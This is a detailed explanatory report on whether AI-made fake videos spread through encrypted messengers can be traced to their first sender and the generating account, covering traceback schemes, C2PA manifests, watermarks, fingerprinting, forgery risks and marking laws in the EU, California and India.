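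With false-answer rates from 0.5% to 4%, the scheme identified between 82% and 99% of the most influential spreaders and, in most settings, fewer than 1% of the least influential. But even with a strict cut-off, it identified about 30% of the people a message had reached, or roughly 230 people. The decoys also give recipients only limited privacy, because at a false-answer rate of 0.5%, a given result can be up to 200 times as likely if a recipient with little influence took part as if she didn't.

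The scheme adds less than 0.3 ms to each message, and tracing a message through 4,000 forwards took less than 13 seconds. It stores only 6 bytes per message, about 0.6 terabytes a day at WhatsApp's volume, but the platform also has to keep a list of everyone each user has exchanged messages with.

### How the designs compare

The schemes differ most in whom they expose and what has to happen first.

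| Scheme | Who is exposed | What triggers it | What the servers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traceback | Everyone from the first sender to the reporter | One report | 36 bytes per message |
| Tree traceback | Everyone who received the message | One report | 104 bytes per message |
| Source tracking | First sender | One report | Nothing per message |
| Hecate | First sender | One report | Nothing per message |
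| Anonymous traceback | First sender | One report | 136 bytes per message |
| FACTS | First sender | Roughly 100 to 1,000 complaints, as chosen | One 12-megabyte table |
| Anonymous complaint aggregation | First sender | An exact number of reports, as chosen | Data from each report, but nothing per message |
| Hop tracking signatures | First sender | A long enough chain of forwards | The tracing data travels in the signature |
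| Impact tracing | The most influential spreaders, and some others | One report | 6 bytes per message and a list of users' contacts |

### Saving, re-sending and other apps

All these schemes track messages sent with the app's forward button. Green points out that many people save a file and upload it again, which breaks the chain of forwards. Compression may also change the file slightly. Perceptual hashes could still match the copies, but only if the messenger collected hashes of what people send. If Bob had saved Alice's video and posted it as a new file, source tracking would name him as its source, although he had no part in making it.

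Even an unbroken chain leads only to the first account that sent the video on this messenger. Peale and colleagues say that their scheme doesn't find a message's real-world author. Alice might have downloaded the video from a public channel or received it in another app, as Wang and colleagues also note. If several people brought it to the messenger separately, there would be several "first senders", and possibly none of them made it. Whoever made it could use a new account and abandon it afterwards.

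Green also objects that if a scheme assumes everyone runs the official app, it could be replaced by a much simpler proposal from V. Kamakoti of IIT Madras, in which the app attaches the sender's account ID to anything new. But Alice could evade Kamakoti's proposal by modifying her app to leave out the ID. This wouldn't work against cryptographic source tracking, because the platform itself supplies her name and Bob's phone rejects the message if the record is missing or wrong. A modified app can still make a forward look new, but the person using it is then recorded as the first sender. Copying and importing are harder for these schemes to address because they don't require a modified app.

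The best reply is that most people who spread a fake may not hide where they got it. Green guesses that Tyagi and colleagues would similarly say that the originator may cheat, but many others will be running the normal app. Bob, for example, believed the video and had no reason to do anything but forward it. A trace that stops short of Alice may still get several steps closer to her than Carol's report did, and a moderator could then ask the last person it reached where the video came from.

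There is little evidence on how often tracing would find the first sender. Green gives no figure for how many people save and re-upload files instead of forwarding them, and neither Peale and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measure it. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that between 1,000 and 100,000 people can retweet a piece of misinformation on Twitter. This suggests that much sharing happens through share buttons, but Twitter is public and people there have different reasons to use them. Their simulation can't show how often people re-upload files, because every copy in it is a proper forward. People could also change their habits if tracing became widely known. WhatsApp's labels and limits on forwarded messages already give some people a reason to copy instead.

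Tracing therefore seems better suited to catching careless spreaders than someone who plans a deception. Green doubts that it would catch any criminal who took steps to avoid it. Tracing might still help against a person who repeatedly posts fakes from the same account, since each successful trace would lead back to that account.

No messenger is known to use any of these schemes, although an Indian rule requires large messaging services to identify first senders. Wang and colleagues describe message franking as deployed, whereas the tracing schemes are still academic designs and prototypes. A messenger might still be able to trace some files without such a scheme. Green warns that some services forward an attachment by passing on a pointer to a single stored copy, which lets the company see which accounts have opened it. WhatsApp, which stores encrypted media for a time to help with forwarding,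 may be able to trace a video this way without seeing what it shows.

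## Does the record that a file was made by AI survive sending and forwarding?

Even a complete trace through the messenger would end at Alice's account and wouldn't show that her video was made with AI. Evidence of that has to come from the file or from the company whose tool she used. The tool may have attached a signed record to the video, hidden a watermark in it, or stored a fingerprint of it in a database. Messengers often destroy the signed record, usually as a side effect of compressing files.

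### How a C2PA manifest works

The main open standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on an Adobe initiative and a joint project of the BBC and Microsoft. A record in this format is called a C2PA manifest, and apps show it to users as "Content Credentials". According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica built the format into a consumer camera in October 2023, Adobe's editing programs use it, and image generators attach manifests to their output.

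Suppose Alice's AI tool supports the standard. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification (version 2.3, 2026) sets out what the tool does when it finishes her video.

1. It writes a set of statements about the video, called assertions. One lists actions, in this case that the tool created the video. Others can hold a thumbnail or the prompt that Alice typed.

2. It hashes the video and puts the result in a further assertion, the hard binding. The manifest will sit inside the video file, so the hash has to skip the part of the file reserved for it.

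3. It hashes every assertion and lists the hashes in a short document called the claim, which also names the tool.

4. It signs the claim with a private key and adds a certificate, in which a certificate authority confirms who holds that key. It can also add a time stamp from an independent service.

5. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the file.

In symbols, with H as the hash function:

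hᵢ = H(assertionᵢ)

claim = (tool, h₁, h₂, …, hₙ)

signature = Sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can check the result with software that verifies the signature using the public key in the certificate, then hashes the assertions and the video again and compares the new hashes with the recorded ones. If someone has changed one pixel, the hard binding fails. If someone has rewritten "created by AI" as "captured by a camera", that assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim, and changing the hash as well would break the signature.

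The software must also check whether the certificate can be trusted. C2PA (2025) keeps a list of approved certificate authorities, much as web browsers do. Certificates expire, and a manifest without a time stamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires, even if nobody has changed the video.

An editing program that supports the standard adds a new manifest and keeps the old one as the record of a "parent" file. Only the newest manifest has to match the current bytes, so a video can keep its history through several rounds of editing if every program along the way supports the standard.

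### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these statements, and that the parts of the file covered by the hash haven't changed since. It doesn't show that the statements are true, as C2PA explicitly states. The signer is normally the company that provides the tool. For example, the Gemini app may display "Info by Google LLC", according to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, so the user has to decide whether to believe Google. A manifest doesn't have to name Alice, although some marks identify the account that made a file.

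*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) argues that even the technical guarantee is too weak. The hard binding can exclude parts of the file, including other metadata such as a location, and a valid manifest does not protect those parts. C2PA's specification calls for covering such metadata "where possible". The paper also argues that promotional material for the standard has sometimes overstated what it does, which could lead the public and policymakers to trust it too much.

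A truthful manifest can also mislead. Someone could take a genuine recording of the election official, make a trivial change with an AI tool, and circulate the result so that the label discredits the whole recording. The Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reversal" attacks for tricks that make real content look synthetic or synthetic content look real. It suggests showing users which parts of the picture were edited.

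A missing manifest currently proves almost nothing. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for news photographs, runs software that fetches images and checks them for manifests. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* reports that the software had found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) by July 1, 2026, up from 0.09% in its first run in May. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that to deter people from deleting manifests, a checker would have to treat a missing one as suspicious. That rule would make more than 99% of the images the IPTC checked suspect.

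### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive changes to the rest of the file. An encoder makes small alterations that people don't notice, and a decoder looks for them later. Some image generators add the watermark as they create the image. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) describes several methods. Stable Signature retrains the part of the generator that produces the final image so that every output contains the same string of bits. Tree-Ring puts a circular pattern into the random noise the generator starts from. A checker then runs the generation process in reverse to recover the noise and looks for the pattern.

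Compression damages watermarks, so a detector has to tolerate some errors, and more tolerance means more false alarms. Take a simple watermark of 32 bits that is the same for every video from one tool. A video without the watermark matches each bit by chance half the time. If the detector accepts up to *e* wrong bits, the probability of a false match is

P(e) = [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + … + C(32,e)] / 2³²

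where C(32,k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of 32. With no errors allowed, a false match happens about once in 4.3 billion videos. With two it happens once in 8.1 million, and with four once in 104,000. That last rate sounds negligible, but a messenger whose users received a billion unmarked videos would wrongly label nearly 10,000 of them as AI-made. Real watermarks use longer strings and error-correcting codes, which improve the trade-off but don't remove it.

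There is stronger evidence on whether watermarks survive deliberate attacks than on whether they survive ordinary compression. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite research in which attackers with moderate resources reduced the detection rate to below 50% for three watermarking methods, including Stable Signature and Tree-Ring. Bengio and colleagues warn about removal and forgery but give no survival rates. Whether a watermark survives a particular messenger depends on the settings the app uses, so a laboratory test at a fixed JPEG quality is only a rough guide.

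Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva suggest a minimum standard for regulators. After six kinds of common processing, a detector should still find at least 70% of marked files while wrongly flagging no more than one in 10,000 unmarked files. An audit of an AI company might reasonably use that standard. It would be far too loose for automatic labels in a large messenger, where a billion unmarked videos could produce 100,000 false labels.

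MobileSyrup reported in May 2026 that Google was working with OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Kakao to add its SynthID watermark to their content. This would make checking easier, because one detector could recognise the output of several companies. The watermark would not help with an open-weight model if the person running the model had switched it off.

Fingerprinting does not change the file. The AI company computes a perceptual hash of everything its tool makes and stores the hashes in a database. A search of the database can match even a compressed copy of Alice's video. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints unsuitable for giving the public high-confidence answers and warn that large databases are expensive to run. They recommend fingerprints for high-stakes manual investigations.

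Fingerprints are also hard to combine with encryption. If Bob's phone looked up every video he received, it would send an outsider a hash of each one, and Scheffler and Mayer reject this kind of design. A moderator could still search the database after Carol reported the video, because she would have chosen to disclose it.

### Finding a lost manifest

A manifest holds detailed, signed information but is easy to lose, so C2PA allows tools to combine it with a watermark, which is harder to lose but has room for very little information. C2PA calls this combination a durable Content Credential.

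1. Alice's tool gives the video an ID number and hides it in the picture as a watermark. It records the ID in the manifest as a "soft binding", which unlike the hard binding can still match after the bytes change.

2. The tool embeds the manifest in the video and stores a second copy in an online repository.

3. A messenger compresses the video and discards the embedded manifest.

4. Someone with the compressed copy reads the ID from the watermark, finds the manifest in the repository and checks its signature.

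A fingerprint can replace the watermark in the last step, though it may return several near matches. Young and colleagues regard two routes as giving a high-confidence result: a valid manifest still attached to the file, or one recovered by watermark, provided that the tool created and signed the manifest in a secure environment.

The recovered manifest is as trustworthy as before, but its connection to the video is weaker. Compression has changed every part of the file, so the hard binding no longer matches and only the watermark links the manifest to the video. If someone copied the watermark onto a genuine recording, the search would return a valid manifest that belongs to a different video. A thumbnail in the manifest would help a moderator notice the mismatch, unless the two videos looked alike.

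### Alice's video in a messenger

The messenger's servers can't compress a video that they can't read, so Alice's phone has to do it before encryption. The app decodes the video, usually reduces its size or quality, and writes a new file. Unless the developers have programmed the app to copy the manifest, the new file won't contain it. Copying the manifest unchanged would not be enough, because the new bytes would not match its hard binding.

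Forwarding the video probably does no further damage. WhatsApp can forward the encrypted copy it already stores, so the group would receive the same bytes as Bob. If Bob instead saved the video and posted it as a new file, it could be compressed again, which would weaken the watermark further. A screen recording would also lose the manifest, and the watermark might not survive.

Published information about particular messengers is poor. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials*, a software company's blog post, lists WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X as services that strip manifests, and LinkedIn as one that keeps and displays them. It says the manifests are lost because services routinely remove all metadata, not because of any policy against provenance. It describes TikTok as a partial exception and advises developers to run their own tests, because results can vary with file format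 and type of upload.

Other guides test for EXIF data, the older, unsigned information that cameras put in photographs. Tracemute, a vendor's site, reports that WhatsApp and Signal re-encode photographs sent in the usual way, which removes most EXIF data on WhatsApp and all of it on Signal. It found that iMessage keeps the data, as does WhatsApp when the user sends the photograph as a file. It also says that Telegram removes EXIF data from most ordinary photographs. *Which Apps Strip Photo Metadata?*, another 2026 guide, says that Telegram doesn't strip metadata at all. Both might be right if they are describing different ways of sending photographs.

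Whether an app preserves EXIF data only partly indicates whether it preserves a manifest. If the app delivers exactly the same bytes, both should survive. But an app that re-encodes a photograph could copy the location and camera model into a new file that no longer matches the manifest's hash.

So Alice could keep the manifest intact in some apps by sending her video as a document, but she has no reason to, since she wants people to believe the video is real.

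### A label inside the encrypted message

Encryption itself preserves every bit of a file, including any manifest. If a messenger's developers wanted to keep provenance, the apps on the phones could do all the work:

1. Before compressing the video, Alice's app reads the manifest and checks it.

2. The app puts the manifest inside the encrypted message along with the video.

3. Bob's phone decrypts the message, checks the signature against a stored copy of the trust list, and displays a label such as "Made with AI".

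4. When Bob forwards the video, his app includes the manifest, and Carol's phone repeats the check.

The most the platform could learn from this is that the message was slightly larger. Phones would not need to contact a certificate authority to check whether it had revoked a certificate, because C2PA lets the signer include that information in the manifest. But recovering a lost manifest from a repository would show the repository's operator that someone had a copy of that particular video.

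Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, reported on September 2 that the Google Messages app for Android could display the Content Credentials of photos, videos and audio files that people receive. To see them, a user presses and holds the message, taps "Info" and looks for "How this was made". The app distinguishes between media from a camera or microphone, media edited with AI, and media edited with other tools. If it can't determine whether an edit involved AI, it shows a notice that the file "may have been edited by AI tools". The web version doesn't have the feature.

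According to Google's help pages, eligible chats in Google Messages are end-to-end encrypted, including files and media. Sood doesn't report where the check takes place, but Google's servers can't read a file in an encrypted chat, so the phone presumably reads the manifest itself. However, Carol would have to think to look for this information, because it is two steps away from the video.

An app like WhatsApp could avoid the mismatch between the manifest and the compressed video by sending the original file, which would use more data and storage. Or it could write a new manifest for the compressed copy that names the original as its parent. Because the platform can't inspect the video before signing the new manifest, the signing key would have to be on Alice's phone, where she might extract it and sign whatever she liked. Young and colleagues conclude that ordinary offline devices can't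 provide high-confidence provenance without a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that keeps keys away from other software. Many phones have such hardware, but a messenger would also have to make sure that the app using it was genuine.

A third possibility is to send the old manifest with the compressed video and use the watermark to connect them. Bob's phone would read the ID from the picture and compare it with the one in the manifest, without contacting a repository. This follows from C2PA's design for soft bindings, but every phone would need a watermark detector. Young and colleagues warn that public detectors allow "oracle attacks", in which someone keeps altering a video and testing it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. They recommend safeguards such as several watermarks or separate keys. Checking a manifest's signature doesn't carry this risk, because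 knowing the public key doesn't help anyone forge a signature.

None of this would stop Alice from removing the manifest before sending the video. It would most help people who share AI-made material openly and recipients who later see it out of context. A parody, for example, could still have its label after ten forwards. The watermark is more likely to help against deliberate deception.

### Forwarding labels already travel this way

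WhatsApp already includes information about a message's history in the encrypted message. Each forwarded message contains a counter, which the app increases every time someone forwards it. The recipient's app reads the counter and shows a "forwarded" label, or "forwarded many times" after a chain of at least five forwards. Since April 2020, the app has let users forward messages with the second label to only one chat at a time. The platform doesn't need to know the count for the labels or the limit to work.

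WhatsApp says in its *Report September 2025* (2025), submitted under the EU's code on disinformation, that the April 2020 limit immediately reduced "virality" by 70%. After WhatsApp further limited forwarding to groups in 2022, the number of forwarded messages sent to groups worldwide fell by about 20%.

These are large effects for a measure that doesn't require reading anyone's messages, but the figures come from WhatsApp, which doesn't define virality in the report or explain how it measured it. A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, and in April 2020 the pandemic was changing what people sent each other. The figures also cover all forwarded messages, true or false, and the limit slows the spread of fact-checks as well as fake videos.

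The figures also don't show that labels work. The 70% fall followed a restriction, which applies whether or not anyone reads the label above the message. An AI label on Alice's video would only inform people. Its effect would depend on whether they noticed it, trusted it and cared, and some might forward the video because it was a good fake.

Alice's video would reach Carol with a count of one, too low to trigger the stricter limit, because Bob's post to the group is the only forward. As with tracing, re-uploading the video would restart the count, and a modified app could omit the counter. A manifest is more robust to tampering because, although Bob could delete it, he couldn't alter it or forge one in the AI company's name.

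### Franking the manifest

If the manifest were part of the message that Bob's phone commits to, Carol's report could prove that he had sent it. This is an inference from how franking and C2PA work, and neither Facebook nor C2PA proposes it. In Facebook's notation, the franking tag would be

T_F = HMAC(N_F, text || file hash || file key || manifest)

The platform would stamp this tag as usual, without learning whether the message had a manifest. When Carol reported the video, the moderator would check the stamp and the opening, which would prove that Bob's account sent this file with this manifest. The moderator would then check the AI company's signature on the manifest, which would show what the company had recorded about the file.

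This would prevent some false accusations. Suppose Bob sends an AI-made parody with its manifest intact. Carol couldn't delete the manifest and report him for passing off a fake as real, because the tag would no longer match. She also couldn't attach an AI company's manifest to a genuine video. If Bob's own message included a label, he couldn't claim the video had reached him without one, though he could still say he hadn't noticed it.

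A messenger that delivered the original file would get most of this without changing its franking scheme. Facebook's attachment messages included a hash of the encrypted file and the key to open it, so franking those messages would also have covered a manifest embedded in the file. The encryption would also need to be committing, as the old kitten attack shows. Franking would not protect a manifest that Carol added to a MIMI report's extension field.

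A franked message without a manifest would prove only that Bob's copy had none. It couldn't show whether Alice removed the manifest, the app discarded it during compression, or her tool never made one.

### Do the marking laws reach private messages?

AI companies have little commercial reason to mark their output, because users may prefer tools that don't. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watermarking* that OpenAI reportedly decided against watermarking ChatGPT's text in 2024 partly for this reason. They reviewed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the EU, dating from January 2022 to January 2025, and found that only seven had passed. Since then, legal requirements to mark AI output have begun to take effect in several places, mostly for the companies that make AI tools.

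In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. Deployers, the people or organisations that use an AI system, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. These duties take effect in August 2026, according to *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 giving tools already on the market more time. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique. A voluntary code of practice provides the detail, and its first draft, from December 2025, favoured combining signed metadata with an invisible watermark.

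The company that made Alice's AI tool has the duty to mark her video. If Alice works for a political campaign, she has to disclose that the video is fake, even if she sends it privately. Article 50 doesn't require this if she is acting on her own, because the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The messaging service has no duty under Article 50 to preserve the mark, because it neither provides nor uses the AI tool.

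California's SB 942, the AI Transparency Act, requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool and to put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. The disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. An October 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to August 2, 2026. From January 1, 2027, it also requires large online platforms to tell users when provenance data is available, and bars them from knowingly stripping it where keeping it is technically feasible.

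AB 853 comes closest to addressing this problem, because its definition of a large online platform includes a "mass messaging platform". The definition also refers to public-facing services that distribute content to people who did not help create it. A WhatsApp channel, which broadcasts to followers, fits that description fairly well, but it is doubtful that a private chat does. If the duty does cover private chats, a messaging app could comply without weakening its encryption by keeping the manifest on the phone and displaying it there.

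India's amended rules for internet intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. Services that let people create synthetic audio or video must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social media services must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, take technical steps to verify the answer, and label the upload if it is. These duties apply when a service displays or publishes material, so they suit public posts better than private messages.

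WhatsApp has started its own AI labelling with channels, the public part of the app. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android* (2026) describes a label in a test version from late August that channel administrators can add to AI-made media. It notes that some countries now require such a label by law, but doesn't name them. The label relies on administrators to disclose that the media is AI-made, which Alice would not do. In a private chat, WhatsApp's servers also couldn't check whether she had labelled a file truthfully, so that would have to happen on a phone.

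## Can a reported file be traced to the AI tool and the account that made it?

Even with an accurate AI label, Carol would know only that software made the video, not who used it. The company that runs the tool may know, because Alice needed an account to use it. To trace the file to her account, the company can search its records for a matching output. It can also hide a user identifier in every file when the tool makes it.

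### Searching the company's records

Suppose the company keeps a log of everything its tool produces.

1. When the tool finishes Alice's video, the company computes its perceptual hash and stores it with her account, the time and her prompt.

2. Carol reports the video, and the moderator sends a copy to the company.

3. The company hashes the copy and looks for stored hashes that differ from it in only a few bits.

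4. An employee compares the reported video with any candidates before the company treats one as a match.

Alice can't prevent a match against the company's log by removing something from the file, because the evidence is on the company's servers. Matching may even work on a screenshot. But it works only while the company keeps its log, and nobody in the EU has to keep one for this purpose. According to IPTC, the EU's code of practice on marking AI content makes fingerprinting and logging optional. PLMJ, a law firm, notes that, according to the code, fingerprinting is more suitable for sound and pictures.

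The most likely wrong match is a similar image made by another user. If two people upload the same photograph of the official and ask for the same change, they may get nearly identical results, and the hash won't show which of them sent theirs to Bob. It is unclear how often this happens. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe their detectors in some detail, but neither description covers searches of past outputs or includes an error rate for them.

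A surviving C2PA manifest would make the search much easier. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, shows an example of what its checking service returns for an image. The result includes the company that signed the manifest, the model, and the time of generation to the second, but not the account. OpenAI could presumably use that time to search only its records of what the model produced in that second.

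### A different watermark for every user

Most watermarks are the same for everyone who uses a tool, but in *Watermark-based Attribution of AI-Generated Content*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024) gave each user a different one. When a user registers, the company assigns them a 64-bit string and hides it in every picture they make with the tool. To trace a picture, the company reads 64 bits from it and compares them with every user's string. If the closest string matches in at least 90% of positions (58 of 64), the company attributes the picture to that user. Otherwise, it treats the picture as not made with its tool.

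Jiang and colleagues tested this with 100,000 simulated users and small pictures from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. The method correctly attributed more than 94% of unaltered pictures for every user, and fewer than 0.1% of users had a rate below 98%. JPEG compression had little effect on attribution until the quality setting fell below 40 out of 100, by which point the pictures themselves were deteriorating. However, an attacker with access to the decoder could remove the mark completely without spoiling the picture. The tests didn't cover video, which the researchers leave for future work.

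The method could identify the wrong person in two ways. The first is by attributing Alice's picture to another user. Jiang and colleagues make this unlikely by choosing strings that are as different from each other as possible. In their tests, any two users' strings differed in about 14 positions or more. Since the detector accepts at most six wrong bits, compression would have to flip at least eight of the bits that distinguish Alice's string from another user's before the detector could match her picture to that user.

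The other is to assign a picture that has no watermark at all, such as a real photograph, to a user whose string happens to fit. This almost never happened in a test on 1,000 pictures, but a test of that size can't reveal an error that occurs once in a million, so it helps to calculate it. Suppose the decoder reads random bits from an unmarked picture. The probability *p* of matching one particular user comes from the earlier formula for a 32-bit watermark, with the length of the mark in place of 32. The probability of matching at least one of *n* users is

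P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is roughly n × p when that number is small. With 64 bits and six errors, p is about 4.5 in a trillion. The table allows about one wrong bit in ten throughout.

| Users | 32 bits, up to 3 wrong | 64 bits, up to 6 wrong | 100 bits, up to 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12% | 1 in 2.2 million | 1 in 650 billion |
| 1 million | 72% | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 65 billion |
| 100 million | Almost certain | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 650 million |

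A 64-bit mark is therefore more than enough for the 100,000 users in the experiment but not for a large AI company. If moderators sent a company with 100 million users a million unmarked pictures, it would wrongly attribute about 450 of them to its customers. To keep the chance of wrongly attributing an unmarked picture below one in 500 million, the company would need log₂(100 million × 500 million), or 56 bits, if it accepted only perfect matches, and about 100 bits if it allowed one wrong bit in ten. Longer marks are harder to hide, though, and average accuracy fell slightly when Jiang and colleagues lengthened one of their watermarks from 64 to 80 bits.

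Real decoders may also do worse than this, because the bits they read from unmarked pictures aren't perfectly random. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a 64-bit mark would still work for 100 million users, with detection and attribution rates close to 100% for marked pictures. The same calculation assumes that each bit from an unmarked picture could match with a probability of up to 0.55. With that probability, the formula for *p* gives a false match for up to 6% of unmarked pictures. In the smaller tests the real rate was well below the corresponding limit, but 6% would be a worrying margin in a system for accusing people.

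The same arithmetic applies to a log of hashes, with *n* as the number of stored outputs. With a log of 10 billion outputs and 64-bit hashes, about 4% of unrelated pictures would match an entry by chance at the same tolerance. The rate would probably be higher in practice because people make many similar pictures. Someone should therefore check the candidate matches.

### Hiding a signed identifier

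Guan, Arosemena and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms*, add a digital signature. They address the problem that a harmless AI-generated picture can become a threat or a lie when someone adds a caption.

1. The AI company writes the user's identifier in a standard format and signs it with a private key.

2. It hides either the whole signature, which is 1,024 bits long, or a 32-bit fingerprint of the signature in the picture.

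3. A classifier examines the picture together with its caption. If it judges the pair harmful, an investigator extracts the hidden data and checks it.

An encrypted messenger's servers can't run that classifier, so Carol's report would have to take its place.

The whole signature is useful only if every bit is recovered correctly. Guan and colleagues tried three ways of hiding it in 1,100 images, and after JPEG compression at quality 50 they couldn't recover it from any image. The fingerprint did much better because they spread each of its bits across many pixels. One version survived the same compression in 97% of images and the other in 77%. After resizing, both survived in at least 98%. The results for blurring, which matters less than compression in a messenger, are unclear because Guan and colleagues write that every whole signature failed but list success rates of 71% to 100% in their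 table.

So the part that survives compression is a fingerprint, which can't be checked with a public key as a signature can. An investigator has to compute each suspect's fingerprint from a stored signature and see which one fits. Guan and colleagues don't report how often this identifies the wrong person, but the formula for *p* allows a rough estimate. After blurring, one version of the 32-bit fingerprint had between one and seven wrong bits. If the detector accepts seven wrong bits, an unrelated picture has about a 1 in 950 chance of matching any given user, so it would match roughly 105,000 people at a company with 100 million users.

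A court could easily overestimate such evidence. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva propose using the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a match is if the accusation is true than if it is false. They suggest that a US court should admit a detector's result only if the ratio is at least 10. The ratio for the 32-bit fingerprint is around 900, so it would pass easily. But its effect depends on the odds beforehand:

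odds after = likelihood ratio × odds before

The fingerprint can help confirm that a suspect made the file, but it can't identify the maker from among all users. If other evidence has narrowed the search to ten equally likely suspects, a match with one of them raises the probability that this suspect made the file from 10% to 99%. If the maker could be any of 100 million users, a match raises the probability to only about one in 100,000.

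### Marks that point to an innocent person

A forged user-level watermark could get a particular person arrested, which is more serious than the embarrassment a forged ordinary watermark might cause an AI company. Suppose Dave has published an AI-generated picture that carries his mark, and someone copies the mark onto a fake picture of the election official. The company's decoder would then attribute the fake to Dave. Signing the identifier doesn't prevent this if the signature covers only the user's identity, as in Guan and colleagues' scheme, because a copied signature is still valid.

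Jiang and colleagues consider forgery difficult for anyone without full access to the watermarking system. They report that a published attack worked on Tree-Ring and two similar watermarks, whose patterns don't depend on the picture's content. It failed on three watermarks whose patterns do, including Stable Signature. But *Reject and Report* (2026), a more recent paper on forged watermarks, describes attacks that need only one marked picture and a substitute AI model. The attacker can transfer the mark to an existing image or generate a new image that carries it.

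*Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes that the company keep a pool of secret keys and pick one at random for each output. The detector rejects any file in which it finds more than one key. Someone who tries to learn the watermark by combining many outputs will probably pick up traces of several keys, so the detector will reject the forgery. The method improved resistance to every attack surveyed in the paper. But it should offer less protection against a forgery copied from a single picture, because that picture contains only one key.

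*Reject and Report* tested an earlier defence and found that it still accepted up to 46% of one type of forgery. When the defence did reject a forgery, the watermark disappeared, so the company couldn't tell the file from an ordinary photograph and would never learn that someone was forging its marks or which pictures they were copying from. The paper's own design preserves evidence of the attempt, so the company can investigate or change its keys. A finding that somebody tried to forge his mark would help Dave far more than a finding that the picture had no mark.

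His best protection may be the log. If the company uses the watermark only to find an account and then checks whether that account ever produced the picture, a copied mark will lead to Dave's records, and the picture won't be there. This would be simpler if the hidden number stood for one output instead of one user, because it would then point to a single log entry. Such a mark would have to be longer, since *n* becomes the number of outputs. At the tolerance in the table, each tenfold increase in *n* takes six or seven more bits. (None of this helps if someone stole Dave's password and made the picture from his account.)

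### Joining the report to the log

Two of the largest AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, don't use marks that identify the user. OpenAI says that its watermarks and manifests include no details about the user, organisation or prompt. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says that nothing in the watermark or its key would let anyone recover information about a user. Tracing a file made with either company's products to an account therefore depends on that company's own records. IPTC reports that the EU's code encourages companies to keep privacy-sensitive information out of their metadata.

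After Carol's report, the moderator has the video and proof that Bob sent it. The AI company may have Alice's account, her prompt and her payment details. To connect these records, the moderator first has to work out which company to ask, which can currently mean trying one company's detector after another. Companies that signed the EU's code have until February 2, 2027, to set up a shared way of directing such queries to the right detector.

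AI companies differ in who can use their detection tools and which types of file the tools accept. OpenAI's public checker accepts images, audio and PDFs but not video, and OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora. Anthropic offers its text detector to groups such as regulators, police, the media and fact-checkers. An independent fact-checking body that judged reports for a messaging service would qualify, but the service's own moderators may not.

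A positive result still doesn't identify Alice. The moderator needs the company's help for that. The company can't verify the franking stamp, which requires the platform's key, but it can compare the video with its own log. It therefore has to trust the moderator only about what happened in the chat, for example that Bob presented the video as real.

The police can identify the account through a court order or similar legal demand. This suits serious crimes, but it takes time, and Guan and colleagues point out that AI companies may operate across several jurisdictions. Alternatively, the companies could agree on a channel for reports that works without either revealing a user's name to the other. The moderator would send only the video and a short explanation. The AI company would then find Alice's account, decide whether it had broken the rules and, if so, suspend it without telling anyone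 else who she was.

Companies already cooperate like this against organised fraud. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and impersonation scams. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp and later passed information to other companies and the authorities. OpenAI has also supplied leads. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts that wrote messages for a romance scam and shared its findings, after which Meta did its own investigation. SecurityWeek's *WhatsApp Takes Down 6.8 Million Accounts Linked to Criminal Scam Centers* describes another 2025 case, in which Meta credited OpenAI with helping to disrupt a campaign.

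These cases involved networks of accounts that were active for some time, which gave investigators patterns to look for. None of the write-ups describes a company matching one reported file to one user. Tracing a single fake video on the eve of an election would be much harder, and the channel would have to work within hours.

The arrangements for CSAM are more formal. US law requires online services that become aware of apparent CSAM to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which makes the reports available to the police. If an AI company reports the account that generated an image and a messenger reports the account that sent it, the Center could in principle connect the two reports. That wouldn't help with images from open-weight models, because there would be no AI company to report the account that generated them.

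### Six cases

The table shows whether a file can be traced through the whole chain linking the AI account, the first sender, the last sender and the report. It assumes that the AI company keeps a searchable log or uses user-level watermarks, and that the messenger has both franking and source tracking, a combination no known messenger has.

| What Carol reports | Which AI account made it? | Who first sent it on the messenger? | Who sent it to Carol? |
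|---|---|---|---|
| Marked content, forwarded in the app | Holds if the mark survives compression (user-level watermark) or the log has a match (fingerprint) | Holds: source tracking or Hecate | Holds: franking |
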